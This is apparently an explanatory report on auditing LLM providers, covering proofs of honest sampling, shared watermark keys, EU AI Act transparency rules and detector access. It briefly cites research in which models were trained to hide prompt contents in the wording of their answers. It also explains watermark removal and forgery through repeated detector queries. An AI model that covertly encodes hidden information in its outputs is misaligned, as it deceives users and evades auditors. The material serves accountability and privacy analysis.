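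The user also has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. This is a serious weakness because the provider has physical access to the machines and can attach equipment to them. Attestation is therefore better at ruling out tampering by a dishonest employee or an outside intruder than by a provider determined to cheat.

The great advantage of protected hardware is that the model runs at almost normal speed, and data-centre chips with this feature are already on sale. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using protected hardware only for the checking server. That server handles a small sample of the traffic, so it can be slow and its code can be simple enough to inspect.

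### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the provider would prove that it knows weights that match the published commitment and that produce exactly the returned tokens when run with the given prompt, settings and seed. The checker doesn't need to see the weights or trust the provider's hardware.

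Such a proof can be much quicker to check than the computation itself. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that

```text
1 2     5 6     19 22
3 4  ×  7 8  =  43 50
```

The checker picks a random column, say (1, 2). Multiplying the second table by it gives (17, 23), and multiplying the first table by that gives (63, 143). The claimed result multiplied by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so it passes. If the provider had changed the 22 to 23, the first number would be 65 and the result would fail. A false result can pass with one unlucky column but almost never passes with a few drawn from a large range. For tables with thousands of rows, the test takes a tiny fraction of the work of a full multiplication. Proofs of inference build on random tests of this general kind, and a zero-knowledge version runs them on numbers that the provider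 has committed to but the checker never sees.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. They also repeat an estimate, obtained by multiplying both figures by 2,000, that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove and 23 days to commit to. That estimate looks too high, because *Sable* evaluates all positions in one pass over the finished text, and a provider shouldn't need a new commitment to the same weights for every token. Even so, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put full proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

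Much of the work in 2026 therefore proves only a random part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* covers models from the small GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is aimed at commercial APIs, chooses the parts using a hash of the complete answer, so the provider can't change the words after learning what the proof will cover. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead reduces the work by auditing a small share of requests.

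Partial proofs are better at catching a provider that deviates from its seed regularly than one that does so in a single answer. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, five of them aren't the tokens the seed would produce, and the proof covers 20 randomly chosen positions. The chance of catching at least one of the five is only about 18%. If the provider changes five tokens in every answer, the chance of catching at least one change reaches 99% after about 24 answers.

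*Sable*'s proof of inference reveals some intermediate values from each conversation in a batch, so only someone entitled to see all those conversations can check it. A proof for an open model doesn't need to hide the weights, but it can save the user storage. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a user check a 70-billion-parameter model with 179 megabytes of storage instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run it.

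### Proving that one watermark key serves everyone

A provider that watermarks its text could address the privacy question by proving a narrower statement. It would publish one commitment to its watermark key, then prove for each answer that it used that key to draw the tokens. The proof wouldn't reveal the key, so it wouldn't help anyone forge or remove the watermark.

*Sable* computes the random number for each token from the seed and the token's position. For a watermark such as Aaronson's, the statement would replace these with the committed key and the context. SynthID-Text would need both, because it uses the key to score the candidates and ordinary random numbers to draw them and settle ties. The wording of the statement matters, since several kinds of identifying mark are compatible with a single key:

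| What the provider could do | What the statement must include |
|---|---|
| Show each account a different commitment | One commitment in a public record that all users can compare |
| Feed the account number into the keyed function | The exact inputs, limited to the key and the preceding tokens |
| Add a second watermark with another key | The whole sampling process, including the source of all other random numbers |
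| Give each account a different system prompt, such as one that prefers certain spellings | A commitment to the same system prompt for everyone |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. If a provider gave each user a personal commitment, each user would have a personal key and every proof would still be valid. Users can prevent this by comparing their commitments, which takes a few seconds and no mathematics. A provider that changes its key regularly would publish a new commitment each time.

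A proof that covers only the detector would need much less computation. The provider would prove that its committed key gives a high score on the user's text, which takes thousands of hash calculations but doesn't require running the model. For a 400-token answer with 30 tournament rounds, the detector computes 12,000 scores. Users with different accounts would then know that their texts all carry the shared mark. But this wouldn't rule out a personal mark, because a text can carry two marks at once.

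Publicly checkable watermarks have the same limit. Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that private detection keys make public auditing difficult, and in *DHMark* they design a watermark that people can check with public information and a registry. If everyone's text matched one registry entry, that would be evidence of a shared mark, but it would not show whether the same text carried other signals.

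### Watermarks agreed through the prompt

*Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet* (Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues, 2026) aims to let a user who is chatting with a stranger find out whether the stranger is a bot. It gives the user a key instead of a proof. The user hides a message to the model's provider in ordinary-looking text, and the user and provider use it to agree on a key. The provider watermarks the reply with that key, and the user tests the reply for the watermark.

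Their main version uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties compute a shared secret from numbers that anyone may see. In a toy version, both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The user picks a secret 6, computes 5⁶ and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 8. The provider does the same with its secret 15 and gets 19. They swap results, then the user computes 19⁶ and the provider 8¹⁵. After dividing by 23, both get the remainder 2, which is their key. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could try every secret, but the real method uses numbers far too large for that.

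This lets the person holding the conversation check for a watermark without the provider's general detector. It works only if the bot's provider takes part, so it wouldn't expose a bot that runs on an unmarked open model.

Brimhall and colleagues' method doesn't show that a provider's ordinary output is free of other signals, and it could make tracing easier. Each key is specific to one conversation, so a provider that kept the keys could later match a published reply to its conversation. The hidden message and the marked reply are both designed to be indistinguishable from normal text, so an outsider couldn't tell that the exchange had happened. A provider that adopted the method would therefore need to say whether it deletes the keys.

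### Honest sampling from a biased model

All these methods take the model's probabilities as given. If training has made a model favour laptop brand A, the model gives A a high probability and honest sampling often produces A. A replay reproduces those answers exactly, and a zero-knowledge proof of them is valid.

Training can also teach a model to hide information in its answers. Mächtle and colleagues cite work by Meier and colleagues in which models were trained to hide the contents of their prompts in the wording of their answers. If a chatbot's software placed the user's name in the prompt, such a model could mark that person's texts even if the provider sampled exactly as it claimed. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case, noting that their system gives no protection when the model is intended to leak information.

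Published commitments still make a trained bias easier to investigate. If the provider proves that every answer comes from the same committed weights, it can't show auditors a neutral model and give customers a slanted one. An auditor's measurement of how often the model recommends brand A then applies to everyone who uses the same prompts and settings, until the provider publishes a new commitment.

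## Inspecting keys, detector access and compliance

If a provider could prove that it uses one key for every customer, an auditor would not need to see the key. Without such a proof, someone has to inspect it at the company. EU law gives some public authorities a way to inspect companies, but its marking rules are meant to make AI content recognisable, so most of them concern whether a mark is present and few concern what else it might reveal.

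### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't cover systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material. It also doesn't cover uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

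Those terms leave a lot open, so the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to fill them in. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a provider that signs must do. The European Commission's web page of the same title describes the Code as voluntary and as adding no obligations to the Act. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. *Watermarking*, the October paper on compliance audits, explains that providers sign anyway because those that don't have to justify their own methods, may have to compare them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests from the authorities.

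| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The experts finish the Code |
| 8 July 2026 | The Commission judges the Code adequate; an amendment to the Act gives older systems more time |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes guidelines on Article 50 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Deadline for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories' watermark detectors must work together |

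Under the Code, signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, but text in a PDF or Word file also needs a signed metadata record. The 200-token threshold exempts a lot of code. In the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, fewer than 1% of Gemma's programming answers reached it, though these were answers to short test problems, and coding agents write much longer programs.

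Signatories must also offer a free detector, and must make it available to the general public if the public may see the content. The main exception is for text watermarks. Because results on text are less reliable, signatories may restrict that detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become established. These experts include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups, all of whom get unlimited free use.

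The Code requires the provider to delete a text submitted for checking immediately after the check. The provider may keep only minimal records, such as traffic logs, for security. On request, it must supply a digitally signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the text. In a dispute, this proves which text the detector checked.

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that polices unsafe products, enforce Article 50. Where one company develops both the model and the chatbot, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do, the Commission's AI Office has the powers of such an authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can demand a signatory's compliance documents and access to the signatory's marking and detection systems if it gives its reasons. It must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never learn the details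 of its findings. Users can't demand any of this, but under Article 85 anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority.

### Steering and account keys in the law

Article 50 doesn't ban steering or require providers to disclose it. A chatbot that always favours laptop brand A can comply as long as its answers carry the mark. Other laws cover some cases. Article 5 of the Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. EU consumer law bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for higher search rankings, so a secretly paid recommendation would probably be illegal. Neither rule would cover a mild political slant that nobody paid for.

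Neither Article 50 nor the Code forbids a separate key for each account. If a watermark contains additional information, however, the Code requires signatories to include that information in the detector's results, so a signatory couldn't put an account number in the watermark without disclosing it there. A per-account key probably falls outside this rule, because the watermark itself contains nothing extra.

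The Code's explicit privacy wording is stronger for metadata than for watermarks. In April, WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation working on video and technology, objected that the second draft acknowledged privacy concerns for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata. Under the final version, signatories who add details to the metadata are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. The rule on watermarks has no equivalent clause.

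Under the GDPR, a key assigned to one person should count as personal data. Article 58 lets a data-protection authority demand information from a company and access its premises and data-processing equipment. Such an authority is better placed to ask who has which key than a market surveillance authority, which mainly checks whether the mark works.

California and China require more identifying detail in a hidden label than the EU does. CEPA, an American policy institute, notes that California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Where feasible, the hidden label must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. China's labelling rules require metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content, but only encourage watermarks. The EU Code only encourages signatories to record the company,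 the system and the time.

The Californian identifier, like the Chinese number, refers to a piece of content rather than a person, so tracing a file to its user would require the provider's logs.

### Five demands and three limits

Nemecek and colleagues end their study with five requirements, each meant to supply evidence that is currently missing:

1. The provider releases matched outputs, with the watermark on and off, and a detector that reports a score as well as a verdict.
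2. The provider discloses its settings, including any entropy threshold below which it switches the watermark off, and how much of its output falls below that threshold.
3. An accredited body audits the keys and the detector, and people can dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.
4. Everyone tests watermarks by the same protocol and reports results by language and type of content.
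5. Every provider's detector accepts texts through a common interface and returns a score with stated error rates.

A provider could meet the first two by itself. Producing matched outputs takes little more than a software switch, and the researchers argue that publishing the settings wouldn't help anyone remove the mark, because the attacks that succeed don't use them. The other three require institutions that no single company can create.

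Their complaint that the Code specifies none of these arrangements is correct on the fourth point, because signatories may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. It is too strong on the fifth. By February, signatories must adopt a shared way of querying detectors, a public marker that shows which detector to use, a joint detector or something comparable, though none of these has to return a score.

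Aremu and colleagues focus on what a watermark reveals about people, and propose three limits. The first is on how finely the provider divides its users, because a key shared by everyone, or by a large group, reveals less than a personal one. The second is on how long a user keeps the same key. Changing keys breaks the link between someone's old and new texts, but only for observers who can't see which new key replaced which old one. The third is on access to the detectors and to the record that connects keys with accounts.

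They haven't tested these limits, and the second does little against the provider itself, which normally has the whole record. They also want rules on who may authorise repeated tracing, for what purposes and under whose oversight, and a way for affected people to contest it.

### An inspection, step by step

Audits of key management are routine in other security-critical fields, as Nemecek and colleagues note, but nobody has the access to do one for text watermarks. The following procedure is a new proposal that combines their list of what an audit must cover with the limits above and the Code's rules. The inspector should ask for logs from before the visit was announced, since a provider could hide problems afterwards.

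1. **Match the software.** Pick production servers at random and compare a hash of the running program with the source code under review. A server that runs something else is a failure, and so is a group of servers that the provider won't include.
2. **See how the provider makes its keys.** A watermark key should come from a random number generator and nothing else. The provider fails if the program that creates keys or scores tokens also takes in an account number, an employer, a country or any other fact about the user.
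3. **Count the keys in use.** The software should log a short fingerprint of the key for every request. Suppose the provider declares a single key and 40 million accounts used the service on Tuesday. Tuesday's log should contain one fingerprint. If it contains two, and the second belongs to only twelve accounts, the inspector has found the kind of targeting that a comparison of randomly chosen accounts would almost certainly miss.
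4. **Check the log against real answers.** Take a few hundred finished answers from live traffic and score them together with the declared key. If the combined score is no better than chance, the log describes a key that the service isn't using. A proof or replay of the sampling would be a stronger check, because the answers could carry a second mark.
5. **Follow a key change.** All accounts should move to the new key at the same time. Staggered changes need an explanation. A new key for every request is a failure if the provider also records which request used which key.
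6. **Look for old keys.** Complete destruction isn't always possible, because the Code requires any replacement detector to recognise content marked earlier. An old key should therefore remain inside the detector and nowhere else. Copies on the servers that generate text are a failure, as are backups of a table connecting keys with accounts.
7. **Read the detector's access log.** It should record who made each query, when, for what purpose and with which key, but not the text, which the provider has to delete. Missing entries are a failure. So are queries that try thousands of keys on one text, or an investigator whose access outlasted the case.
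8. **Generate matched outputs.** Run the same prompts with the watermark on, with it off, and with it off again using a new random seed, as Nemecek and colleagues did on open models. The provider fails if the watermark changes quality by more than a tolerance set in advance. It also fails if the "off" answers, taken together, score above chance with any key it holds.
9. **Measure the errors.** Test the detector on unmarked texts in each language and of each type that the provider claims to cover. With a stated false-positive rate of 1%, it should flag about 10 of 1,000 texts, give or take 3. If it flags 20 in Polish, the stated rate is wrong for Polish.

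The last step matters because an overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a particular language or type of text. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of 11 languages in which detectability varied, and they know of no deployed watermark with published results by language. In their own tests, the detector found 56 to 59% of marked prose at 400 tokens but did poorly on code, partly because 25 to 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

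The third step is the most important for privacy and the easiest to fake, because a provider that writes the log can record the same fingerprint every time. The inspector therefore has to find the line of code that produces the fingerprint and confirm that it reads the key actually in use. This is why the first step has to come before the third.

### Verdicts that allow for doubt

A detector that outputs only yes or no has to classify even ambiguous texts as one or the other. *Watermarking* proposes a third result, "inconclusive", and a method, which an inspector can check, for deciding when to use it.

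The provider first collects texts that it knows to be marked and texts that it knows to be unmarked. It sorts them into cells by language, length, subject, model version and amount of editing. When a disputed text arrives, the detector compares its score with the scores in the matching cell:

- The first number, p₀, is roughly the share of unmarked texts that score at least as high. If it is 1% or less, the detector rules out "unmarked".
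- The second, p₁, is roughly the share of marked texts that score no higher. If it is 10% or less, the detector rules out "marked".

If only one of the two possibilities is ruled out, the other is the verdict. If both or neither are ruled out, the result is inconclusive. The limits differ because wrongly attributing a text to the model does more harm than missing a mark.

Suppose a cell contains 499 marked and 499 unmarked texts. The exact formula adds one to each count and divides by 500. If 2 unmarked texts score as high as the disputed one and 150 marked texts score no higher, p₀ is 3/500, or 0.6%, and p₁ is 151/500, or 30%, so the verdict is that the evidence supports a watermark. For a more heavily edited text, the counts might be 40 and 60, which gives a p₀ of 8.2% and a p₁ of 12.2%. Neither possibility is ruled out, so the detector should return no verdict.

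If a cell has fewer than 99 unmarked texts, p₀ can't be as low as 1%. An inspector can therefore tell, without running any tests, that a claimed 1% error rate for a cell with 50 texts is wrong.

The paper tests the method on a simulated one-round tournament watermark. After 10% of the tokens were replaced at random, the detector supported a watermark in only 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it supported a watermark in 90% of marked texts. At least for this weak watermark, the Code therefore requires a mark at a length well below that needed for reliable detection after editing. SynthID-Text normally uses 30 rounds, so the figures for Gemini or Claude would be different.

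The cells have to match the texts people submit. When the simulated detector was trained on clean text and then tested on text with 15% of its tokens replaced, it wrongly ruled out a watermark in at least 80% of marked texts, instead of the intended 10%. A provider that tests only unedited output could make this error without noticing.

The paper also describes an easy mistake in claims about editing. With SynthID-Text, 59% of the evidence survives when 10% of the tokens are replaced. The detector then needs 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as much text, because it doesn't know which tokens survived and averages over all of them. A provider might wrongly conclude that it needs only 1/0.59, or 1.7, times as much. In the simulation with 4,000 tokens, a provider making this mistake would claim that the mark survives the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true limit was about 20%. An inspector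 can test such a claim by editing a few hundred marked texts.

These error rates don't hold for someone who keeps testing until a result comes back positive. If a teacher checks 30 unmarked essays at a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of falsely flagging at least one is 26%. The paper therefore recommends setting rules on repeated queries before anyone uses the detector.

### Checking a text without the key

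An independent body could also build its own detector. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes TTP-Detect, which lets a trusted third party detect a watermark without seeing the key. The provider only has to give the third party an ordinary text API with a switch that turns the watermark on and off.

The third party sends many prompts with the switch in each position and trains a small language model to tell the two sets of answers apart. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar features are close together. The third party then compares a disputed text with fresh marked and unmarked answers. One score uses the closest answers. If eight of the ten closest are marked and all ten are about equally close, this score is 0.8. Another uses the text's distance from each group as a whole. The third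 party also uses another model to measure whether the text's words are more or less predictable than usual, since some watermarks shift this slightly. It combines the results with a formula fitted to known examples, including deliberately edited ones, and uses a large set of unmarked texts to set the threshold.

Wang and colleagues report that the method reliably recognised a wide range of published watermarks and kept working under attack. This is promising for an authority that doesn't want to depend on the provider's verdict, and OpenAI's API already offers the required kind of switch for some models. But the third party still depends on the provider to mark the answers it receives in the same way as everyone else's.

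The method can learn only from patterns that recur, so it should work poorly on watermarks that use long contexts, and it would learn nothing from an undetectable one. Personal keys would also be a problem, because the third party would train on texts marked with its own key. If the detector recognised new answers from the third party's account but not from other accounts, different keys would be one likely reason.

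### Who should be able to run the detector

As of early December 2026, the public still can't use either company's text detector. Anthropic's is open to the expert groups on the Code's list and to selected enterprises. OpenAI announced in October that access would start with researchers, a narrower group than the Code lists. The deadline for older systems has passed, so a newspaper or fact-checker that OpenAI turns away has grounds for a complaint.

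One reason to restrict access to a detector is that attackers can use it to remove or forge a watermark. With unlimited queries, an attacker can change a few words, test the text again and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. A forger can use the same method to edit text until the detector does find one. Restricting access gives only limited protection against removal, because a theoretical result that Nemecek and colleagues cite shows that an attacker who can rewrite text and judge its quality can remove any quality-preserving watermark without using the detector. Preventing forgery is a stronger reason for limits, and capping the number of queries would address much of that concern.

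Publicly checkable watermarks would let users verify more. Anyone can test a text for such a watermark with a public key, but only the holder of a separate secret key can create one. SynthID-Text uses the same secret key to create and detect the mark, so publishing Anthropic's key would let anyone forge Claude's mark.

The second reason, which OpenAI has given, is the risk of false accusations. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that a detector could flag a passage written mostly by a human but edited with AI, and that nobody can independently confirm the result.

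The Code keeps the detector from the public but requires that experts, including educational institutions, get access. A university can therefore test a student's essay while the student can't. The restriction protects the student from accusations by classmates and strangers, but not from those by the university, which is the most familiar accuser and can fail them.

A limited right of access for anyone facing an accusation would be better than either extreme. The student would receive the signed result and the score, and could submit a small number of other texts. Essays written before the chatbot existed would be especially useful, because if the detector flags them, the student has evidence that it makes mistakes on their writing.
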